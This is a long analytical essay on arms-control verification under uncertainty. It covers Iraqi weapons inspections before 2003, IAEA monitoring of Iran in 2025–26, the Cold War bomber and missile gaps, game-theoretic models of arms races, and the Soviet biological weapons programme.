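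By the summer of 1995 Iraq had admitted to producing biological agents in bulk but still denied putting them into weapons. It was threatening to stop cooperating unless the UN lifted sanctions. On 9 August Kamil fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they withdrew their threat and admitted to a larger biological programme. Kamil told inspectors about the old programmes and said Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. The Survey Group later found this to be essentially true, but inspectors in 1995 had reason to doubt him because he had spent years deceiving them. He returned to Iraq the following February, and his relatives killed him.

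Over the next three years Iraq and the inspectors clashed repeatedly over access. In October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

There was better evidence that Saddam intended to rearm than that he still had weapons. Several of his officials had heard him say, or had inferred, that he would restart the programmes after sanctions ended. He told scientists to keep their plans in their heads. But he had no written plan for a restart and no staff working on one, and the Survey Group found no evidence that he had tried to rebuild a nuclear programme after 1991.

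### Was Saddam bluffing?

The most common explanation is that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he wanted his enemies to think he might still have banned weapons. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) summarises the Iraq Survey Group's conclusion that he wanted to benefit from this ambiguity in dealing with Iran, Israel and opponents at home.

The best-known evidence is an account of a meeting at which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When someone suggested removing all doubt about this, he refused because he thought it would encourage an attack. His reasoning closely matches deterrence by doubt, but the account comes from Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of Saddam's closest associates, who gave it as a prisoner after the war. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes al-Majid as talkative and evasive under interrogation, especially about his own part in gassing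 the Kurds. He had less reason to lie about this meeting, but his memory is weaker evidence than a recording.

In June 2004 Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage. This supports the view that Iran was the enemy he had in mind, and *Regime Strategic Intent* also names Iran as his main reason for wanting the weapons. But he was not clearly confessing to a bluff, because a fully armed state also has reason to hide its vulnerable points from an enemy. Arms-control scholars call this problem the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance also reveals information that helps the rival.

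Iraq's public statements do not fit well with the idea that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons. Its foreign minister insisted in July 1995 that Iraq had met its obligations, and Iraqi officials continued to say so. To bluff Iran and still get sanctions lifted, Saddam would have had to deny having weapons and hope that Iran did not believe him. He may have tried this. But there is no good evidence that Iran was planning an attack that doubt about Iraq's weapons could have prevented, so even if Saddam was bluffing, nobody can show that it worked.

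Another explanation is that Saddam was protecting himself. The bodyguard units and security services that kept him alive had also hidden weapons equipment and documents in the early 1990s. To find out how Iraq had hidden them, inspectors had to investigate those organisations, including their offices, their communications and the palaces they guarded. What the inspectors learned would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to kill him.

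Saddam's fear was reasonable. In June 1996 Iraqi security forces broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. That same month Iraq barred inspectors from several sites connected with the security units. In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that the United States had collected intelligence through the inspection teams. The bombing in December 1998 had hit some of the units that guarded Saddam.

The pattern of Iraqi obstruction in 1996–98 suggests that Saddam was mainly trying to protect himself rather than to look armed. The worst confrontations with inspectors were over palaces and other security sites, while routine monitoring of factories continued for most of that time. If he had mainly wanted to look armed, he could have obstructed inspectors at chemical plants and missile factories. This does not rule out that he also liked the doubt his obstruction created.

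*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) gives another reason why Iraq did not simply confess. Its leaders had cheated, and each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. For example, after Kamil fled in 1995, Iraq admitted more than it ever had, and the UN responded by destroying more of its factories and making inspections more intrusive. Anyone in Baghdad who had argued for honesty would have had few benefits to point to.

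Braut-Hegghammer also argues that the leaders could not fully control their subordinates. After Kamil's flight, about 500 nuclear scientists and officials had to sign promises not to hide equipment or documents, and the office that dealt with inspectors put its own people into ministries and state companies to look for violations. A captured record from July 1998 shows the defence minister demanding to know why inspectors had found weapons documents. Outsiders could not tell whether a file had been forgotten or deliberately hidden.

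These explanations apply to different moments. The secret destruction of 1991 was an attempt to cheat without getting caught. Self-protection explains much of the obstruction later in the decade, and the cheater's dilemma explains why Iraq's admissions came late and only under pressure. Deterrence by doubt best explains why Saddam did not work harder to resolve the remaining questions. By the winter of 2002, even full cooperation might not have answered them, because nobody could recreate records Iraq had not made in 1991.

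### From doubt to invasion

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also said that it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, found that all of these judgments were wrong.

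This was partly because the agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They did not want to miss a hidden programme again. In 1997 they agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but they could not say whether it had already started.

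With little new information about Iraq's weapons, analysts reasoned from Saddam's record. The commission thought this was a fair starting point. But over time analysts went from suspecting that Iraq had the weapons to presuming it, and they began to require evidence that it did not.

This affected how they interpreted Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes were identical in size and material to those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Once they reasoned this way, neither a confession nor a denial could have counted against their theory. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had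 made it up.

Debs and Monteiro argue that doubt could have led to war even without such errors, because a government that might miss the signs of a rival arming has a reason to attack early. In their theory, war becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the feared shift in the balance of power grows relative to the losses expected from fighting. They use this to explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage to South Korea with ordinary artillery, whereas Iraq looked easy to defeat after the Gulf War.

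The attacks of 11 September 2001 help explain the timing of the war. They reduced the Bush administration's trust in its own warning systems and raised the fear that Iraq might give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Vice President Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat even a 1% chance of such a disaster as a certainty. In terms of expected loss, going to war over a 1% risk makes sense only if the disaster would be at least a hundred times as bad as the war.

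Baliga and Sjöström's model helps explain why ambiguity became so much more dangerous for Saddam after 2001. In the model, the fear that Iraq would arm terrorists is the fear that the small power is crazy. As the big power raises its estimate of that chance, it expects more harm from leaving an armed rival alone. Some opportunists, who used to hold back because the rival might be armed, then turn into hawks, who see that possibility as a reason to attack.

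In an exchange with Debs and Monteiro, the political scientist David Lake objected that there was hardly any uncertainty in Washington in 2002, because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. He also thought their theory did not explain why Saddam failed to disclose the true state of his weapons programs when war was almost certain, or why the administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after victory. Lake's own explanation for Saddam's behavior was that he was addressing several audiences at once, including Iran and Iraq's Shia majority.

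Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of detecting it in time. The intelligence estimate gives them some support, because the agencies had only "moderate confidence" in their judgment about the nuclear programme. Lake's objection about costs is harder to answer. The theory requires the expected cost of war to be low compared with the danger, and the administration's estimate was low partly because it left out the occupation. A realistic estimate would have raised the threshold for attacking, whatever anyone believed about the weapons.

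Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, and over the next few months they carried out more than 700 inspections. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March 2003. The inspections could in principle have supplied hard information, but finding no weapons at the inspected sites could not prove that there were none elsewhere in Iraq.

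### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Before June 2025, inspectors knew much more about Iran's nuclear programme than anyone had known about Iraq's. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, far above what power stations need and fairly close to the 90% typical of bombs. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) put Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran pointed out to the agency that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment to 60% and that inspectors were monitoring the whole stock.

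Monitoring had serious gaps elsewhere. In February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. In 2022 it had removed cameras and other monitoring equipment, and the IAEA (2025) had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued on 31 May, linked three undeclared locations to an organised nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Iran blamed sabotage for the traces of uranium that inspectors had found.

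On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Iran restricted access after the attacks, and inspectors could check less and less.

| Date | What inspectors could check | What they could not check |
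|---|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Known enrichment plants, almost daily, and the uranium stock | Centrifuge production and undeclared sites |
| By 27 February 2026 | All but one of the undamaged sites, at least once since the attacks | The bombed sites and the uranium stock |
| Early June 2026 | The Bushehr power station | All other sites |
| November 2026 | Bushehr, last visited in September | All other sites |

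By February 2026 the IAEA was relying on commercial satellite photographs to monitor the bombed sites. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) described regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the photographs could not show what the vehicles were doing. Iran refused access, saying that normal inspections were impossible while it was under threat of attack. The agency answered that its rights did not depend on the removal of threats. Iranian and American negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 26 February and planned technical talks for the following week, but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

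The second attack fits Debs and Monteiro's theory in that it came when information about Iran's uranium was at its worst, but it fits badly in other respects. American and Israeli intelligence agencies saw no immediate nuclear threat in the weeks before the war, according to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*, which summarises New York Times reporting. They had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment, and they believed much of its uranium lay buried. The campaign also concentrated on conventional military targets. If the main aim had been to end the doubt about the uranium, the attackers would have needed to find it and remove or destroy it.

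American intelligence estimates suggest that the attacks gained little. Before June 2025, analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the American strikes they raised this to between nine months and a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change it, as Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro had argued against a preventive attack on Iran because it would be expensive and was very unlikely to end the programme, and these estimates suggest they were right about the programme.

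In 2003 the United States was wrong about whether Iraq had weapons programmes. By contrast, nobody disputed in June 2025 that Iran had enriched uranium. The disagreement was about what Iran intended to do with it, which inspectors could not settle by measuring the stockpile. Iran was also exposed because inspectors had shown that it was close to a bomb, but it had no bomb to deter an attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist attacks a rival that it knows to be unarmed.

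The attacks may also have changed Iran's intentions. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not building a nuclear weapon. By July 2026 they believed that its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was seeking a warhead for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Khamenei had succeeded his father, who died in the first strikes of the war, so the change may owe as much to the new leader as to any lesson about deterrence. The July assessment is also a judgment about intentions, which is the hardest kind to check.

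Inspections have become harder to restore. Both rounds of attacks followed critical findings by the agency, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (November 2026). The United States has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has seen no sign that Iran is repairing the bombed plants, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But he cannot say where the uranium is, and Iran will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good.

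## The missile gap and how exaggerated claims drive arms build-ups

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely claimed that his country was mass-producing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. Many Americans believed him. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, and politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

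### The bomber gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. On 13 July 1955, American officers at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had shown. They estimated the Bison factory's floor space from wartime German photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts, that production would speed up with practice, and that a second factory would follow. In 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

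The officers may have counted some aircraft twice. The historian Timothy Naftali, in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, describes as fact a trick in which the same bombers flew in a long loop. But the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, treats this as a later theory that nobody has confirmed.

Economists at the CIA found better evidence in the tail numbers of the Bison bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the bombers in batches of five, not ten as the forecast had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

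The dispute over Soviet bombers was still unresolved when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Analysts could now accept that the Soviet Union was not building a huge bomber fleet, because they thought it had chosen missiles instead. In November they forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had essentially kept the old number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, an estimate from December 1957, also defines a "substantial" force as 500 missiles, and calls this definition arbitrary.

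### Khrushchev's boasts and the American forecasts

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This was cheap talk, and in Fearon's model a rival should learn nothing from it. But in June a CIA paper treated it as fact that mass production had begun, probably because the Soviet Union also had achievements it could not have faked. Anyone could track Sputnik in orbit, and American sensors had followed Soviet missile tests. This was hard information that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM. It did not show how many they had built, but it made a large number easier to believe.

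By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs in tests, which suggested a small programme. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, and knew from its experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service. Either the Soviet Union was nowhere near having hundreds of missiles, or the CIA was missing most of the tests. Lanphier believed the CIA was missing them. He took his case to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, and the two confronted the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. A committee of several agencies searched for undetected tests and found none.

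A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but there had been only 15. In August the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Forecasts then began to fall, though slowly. The table gives successive estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961, when the true number was four. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row is an estimate of Soviet strength at about the time it appeared.

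| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

The Army and Navy came closest to the true size of the Soviet missile force, partly for reasons other than better analysis. They competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's case for a large American one. The head of naval intelligence also had a record of underestimating Soviet science, and had refused to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb for years after its first test.

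The gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In October John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Dulles had briefed him for two hours in July, as Day points out in *Of myths and missiles*, although it is sometimes said that nobody had shown Kennedy the intelligence. The briefing could not have settled the matter, because the agencies disagreed. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

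President Eisenhower was more sceptical. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned that many of the assumptions behind it had been wrong. He could not share much of his evidence, because U-2 spy plane flights over Soviet territory were secret until the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960.

### Why the estimates ran high

Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which critics compared with how many the United States planned to build. That month the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, switched to estimates of how many the Soviet Union would probably build. The new figures were lower, and Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for them had changed.

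If being caught unprepared would do far more harm than buying unnecessary missiles, a government should buy them even when the danger is unlikely. But that reasoning already allows for caution, so a government that starts from an inflated probability is being cautious twice. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, made a similar error. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were allowing for a small one, because they had seen only estimates of about 500 and did not know that some agencies expected 50.

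Analysts also made assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted. In August 1960 the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, conceded that there was too little direct evidence to establish the size of the Soviet missile programme. It relied partly on general ideas about Soviet strategy. The agencies calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with their assumptions to predict Soviet goals. The Air Force was more confident in its view that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would build enough missiles to get it.

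The Air Force had an interest in this view. If the Soviets had more missiles, the United States would need more of its own, both to hit the additional targets and to replace those lost in a surprise attack. Convair, which hoped for a large order, had the same interest. But budgets cannot be the whole explanation, because the CIA did not buy missiles and its forecasts for 1961 were also far too high.

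Another cause was the way analysts treated missing evidence. By April 1960 they had not confirmed a single operational launch site outside the Soviet test range. The Air Force answered that U-2s had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could be elsewhere. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Once analysts expect concealment, they no longer treat a photograph showing no missiles as evidence that there are none. American analysts reasoned about Iraq in much the same way forty years later.

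Others thought the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force was a reason to doubt that it existed. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, worked out that a programme of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be very hard to hide. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote to the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate that dismissing negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

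### Corona, Penkovskiy and the September estimate

In August 1960 an American satellite from the secret Corona programme sent back its first film of the Soviet Union. That mission produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. The images were blurrier than those from U-2s, but satellites could cover far more ground, and the Soviet Union could not shoot them down. States later relied on such satellites for arms control.

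The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge ICBM programme when it barely existed. CIA analysts did not consider one man's word enough. In June and July 1961 Corona photographed two ICBM complexes, and over the summer it became clear that many other suspected sites were empty or had barely been started.

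*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a new National Intelligence Estimate issued on 21 September, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where such missiles were most likely to be, which was enough to rule out a large force. At eight launchers per complex, the figure they used for new sites, 200 launchers would need 25 complexes, and the agencies should have seen about 12. They had found five confirmed or possible ones. A few more launchers could still have been hidden in the remaining areas, which is partly why the range went as high as 25.

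The estimate also explained why there were so few Soviet ICBMs. The first model weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous ground facilities, and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that wide deployment would follow. After correcting that assumption, they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

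Khrushchev's boasts had some basis when it came to Western Europe. According to the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of the region.

On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. According to the text in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He gave no figure for Soviet missiles, but the columnist Joseph Alsop had already published the main finding of the September estimate, "well under 50 ICBMs". Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, so he could see that the estimate was accurate, which was strong evidence that the Americans had discovered his secret.

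### The American build-up

When the missile gap scare began in 1957, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. After Sputnik, it started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Its first ICBM was ready in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. By September 1961, the United States had about forty ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

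The build-up continued after the correction. That same month the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was planning weapons orders for the 1963 budget. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed 100 Minuteman missiles, a new solid-fuel ICBM, at protected sites and another 50 on mobile launchers. For the protected sites, the Air Force had asked for 600, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 300, and the Army and Navy for 100 each. In the speech announcing that the United States was ahead, Gilpatric said the country was speeding up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and expanding its capacity to build Minutemen. The government eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen.

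The Bulletin calls the ICBM programme a mistaken sprint that brought the missiles into service sooner than necessary, and warns against repeating the error with AI. The false belief in a Soviet lead very probably sped up the programme's early stages. In 1959, Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* urged the government to build Minuteman and Polaris as fast as it could because of a feared three-to-one Soviet lead.

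But some of the build-up would have happened anyway. The Atlas programme was under way before Sputnik. American bombers sat at a limited number of bases, so missiles in submarines or underground silos were more likely to survive a surprise attack. That was a good reason to buy some of these missiles even if the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States.

Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. They may have been less certain at the time than he remembered, because the official estimate in June was still that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By the autumn the government knew that the United States was ahead, but it kept building missiles.

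According to Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, wondered whether the planned missile numbers were too high because they rested on an exaggerated estimate. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, made a stronger case. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* included a table of projected Soviet deaths in a war with different numbers of Minutemen. With no Minutemen, other American weapons would kill 115 million people. The total rose to 158 million with 950 Minutemen and 165 million with 1,400. The last 450 missiles added only 7 million deaths to a total already far beyond anything a Soviet leader could accept.

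Gordon thought Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up if the president backed it strongly. That suggests domestic politics had helped to keep missile numbers high after the evidence for a gap had disappeared. The false belief in a gap explains the hurry of the late 1950s much better than it explains the decision to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

### What the bluff gained and what it cost

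Khrushchev told his son that the number of Soviet missiles "wasn't so important", as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, thinks Khrushchev was covering up a weakness. After visiting the United States in 1959, Khrushchev decided that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers, at a time when its leaders were worrying about balconies collapsing on apartment blocks. He chose to cut conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to build, and he feared that the United States would exploit his weakness in the meantime.

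Khrushchev may even have been able to see how well his bluff was working. The historian John Prados told an audience at the JFK Library that William Whalen, an American officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff, was a Soviet spy with access to the national intelligence estimates.

Khrushchev's bluff gained him little that lasted. He wanted Western troops out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. In late 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, but NATO stayed united and the deadline passed. He renewed the pressure in 1961, and again the troops stayed. Naftali argues that an American president could not safely assume Khrushchev was bluffing, so the boasts may have made Washington more careful. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the Soviet army around Berlin and the real missiles aimed at Western Europe.

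The United States had been building missiles partly in response to Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles. By late 1961 there was a real missile gap, with the Soviet Union behind, and anyone who read American newspapers could know it.

Some historians argue that this exposure helped lead to the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, close enough to hit much of the United States. It had hundreds of these missiles but very few ICBMs, so moving some to Cuba was a quick way to threaten American cities. The timing fits this argument, since Khrushchev made the decision in the spring after Gilpatric's speech. But he also wanted to protect Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion of April 1961, and to respond to similar missiles the United States had put in Turkey. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric described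 the Cuban missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate matters for Berlin and NATO, but not as a major strategic move.

The shortage of ICBMs is a more convincing cause than Gilpatric's speech. Without the speech, Khrushchev would still have been short of ICBMs, although he might have felt less pressure to act quickly.

### When arming provokes arming

Khrushchev expected a claim of strength to make the United States back down, but it led the United States to build more weapons. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) use a simple game that helps explain the difference. Two countries simultaneously choose whether to build weapons or hold back. Building costs c. A country that builds alone gains µ from being ahead, and a country that holds back alone loses d from being behind. If both hold back, each gets zero. They call d the motive of fear and µ the motive of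 greed.

The table shows one country's payoffs when c is 4. In the fear columns d is 10 and µ is 2, and in the greed columns these two numbers are swapped.

| | Fear: rival builds | Fear: rival holds back | Greed: rival builds | Greed: rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −4 | −2 | −4 | 6 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A fearful country does best by copying its rival. If the rival builds, the country loses 4 by building and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, building is a waste of money. Economists call such choices strategic complements. A greedy country does best by doing the opposite of its rival, because an arms race is worse for it than falling behind but a lead is worth having. Economists call these choices strategic substitutes.

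Suppose q is the probability that the rival builds. The fearful country builds if

−4q − 2(1 − q) > −10q,

which means q is above 25%. For the greedy country the condition is

−4q + 6(1 − q) > −2q,

which means q is below 75%. A boast that raises q from 10% to 30% therefore starts a fearful country building. One that raises it from 70% to 80% makes a greedy country stop.

If Khrushchev saw the United States as a greedy state that would exploit any weakness, boasting about Soviet missiles made sense. But many Americans were afraid of falling behind, and his boasts gave them a reason to build more missiles.

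### How a small fear can spread

In practice, neither government knows the other's cost of building weapons. Suppose each country's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 8, and only its own government knows the figure. As before, d is 10 and µ is 2.

1. A government with a cost below 2 builds whatever its rival does. There is a 25% chance that the rival is like this.
2. Faced with a 25% risk, any government with a cost below 4 builds. That raises the risk to 50%.
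3. At 50%, any government with a cost below 6 builds, so the risk becomes 75%.
4. At 75%, every government builds.

Three quarters of these governments would have held back if they had been sure their rival would too. If costs instead range from 0 to 16, the same steps slow down and stop at a cost of 4, so only a quarter of governments build. The wider range includes governments with costs above 10, which would hold back even if they knew the rival was building.

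Khrushchev wanted to spend money on housing, which suggests that an arms build-up was costly for him. American leaders might have been less afraid if they had known what he wanted, but he hid it because he thought it would make him look weak.

Better communication can sometimes stop the spiral. Baliga's objection to cheap talk about nuclear arms seems to apply here too, since every government wants its rival to hold back. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found a way round it. Governments with middling costs of arming care most about matching their rival, so they are willing to send a tough message that reveals their costs are middling. Both sides hold back if both send tough messages, but both build if one message is tough and the other is friendly.

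The most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both send friendly messages. When two governments exchange friendly messages, the peaceful ones hold back and accept the risk that they are facing an aggressor. Because governments between the two extremes don't send friendly messages, that risk is small enough to accept, provided aggressors are rare. The chance of an arms race can then fall from 100% to almost zero. This depends on both sides understanding the messages in the same way, which is difficult for rivals who expect each other to lie.

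### When doubt prevents an attack

Uncertainty has a different effect when a country does not know whether its opponent is greedy or fearful. *The Hobbesian Trap* shows this with a simpler version of the inspections model, in which a big power may attack a small one. Weapons deter a greedy big power, as they deter the opportunist, but a fearful big power attacks only to remove weapons, so it would leave an unarmed rival alone.

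Suppose the greedy power attacks if it thinks its rival is less than 30% likely to be armed, and the fearful one attacks if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be armed. A small power can avoid attack by either type if it runs a weapons programme with a 40% chance of success and never reveals the result. If inspectors published the result, there would be a risk of war either way, because the fearful type would attack an armed country and the greedy type would attack an unarmed one.

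This only works if there is a space between the two thresholds. If the fearful power attacked at 20%, any programme large enough to deter the greedy power would provoke the fearful one. The small power must also be unsure which type it faces. If it knew the big power was greedy, it would reveal any weapons it had, as in the full-disclosure equilibrium. In this version, the big power can see the programme's size but not whether it has succeeded. American analysts in 1960 did not even know the size of the Soviet programme.

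Fear of a rival's weapons can also make a government more cautious in a crisis while giving it more reason to arm. In 1938, fear of German bombers made British leaders less willing to fight over Czechoslovakia and gave them more reason to build fighters. Khrushchev's boasts may likewise have made American presidents more careful over Berlin while they ordered more missiles. Any such caution was temporary, but the United States still had the missiles after his bluff failed.

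## Restraint without inspections: germ weapons, nuclear tests and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union promised each other restraint during the Cold War. Three of their promises covered things that neither side could fully check: germ weapons, nuclear tests and short-range nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union secretly broke its promise on germ weapons and openly ended its pause in nuclear testing. The warhead withdrawals went better, although nobody outside Russia knows how completely it carried them out.

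Four things help explain these outcomes: what a side could gain by cheating, how easily it could hide the cheating, whether each side wanted the weapon regardless of what its rival did, and what each believed about the other.

### The ban on germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which spread disease with bacteria, viruses or natural poisons. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His government thought germ weapons had little military use, and it already had a large nuclear arsenal. It destroyed its germ weapons between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign reporters watched, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

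The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention allows research on vaccines and other defences, which uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons work.

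The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was setting up the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Zilinskas places the decision to start the programme between 1969 and 1971. A top-secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but answered to the Defence Ministry. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs deadlier and harder to treat.

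### What the Soviet Union wanted from the weapons

Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg asked former Soviet weapons scientists how the military planned to use these germs. Some thought contagious diseases were meant to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Many named China as the target because of its huge population. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) presents the attack on survivors as the Soviet plan for all-out war, but none of the scientists had the clearance to see war plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, the Soviet Union never finished the system for carrying germs on its SS-18 missiles.

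Because the weapons were secret, enemies would have no defences ready, but the weapons also could not deter anyone. Secret weapons have the same drawback in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

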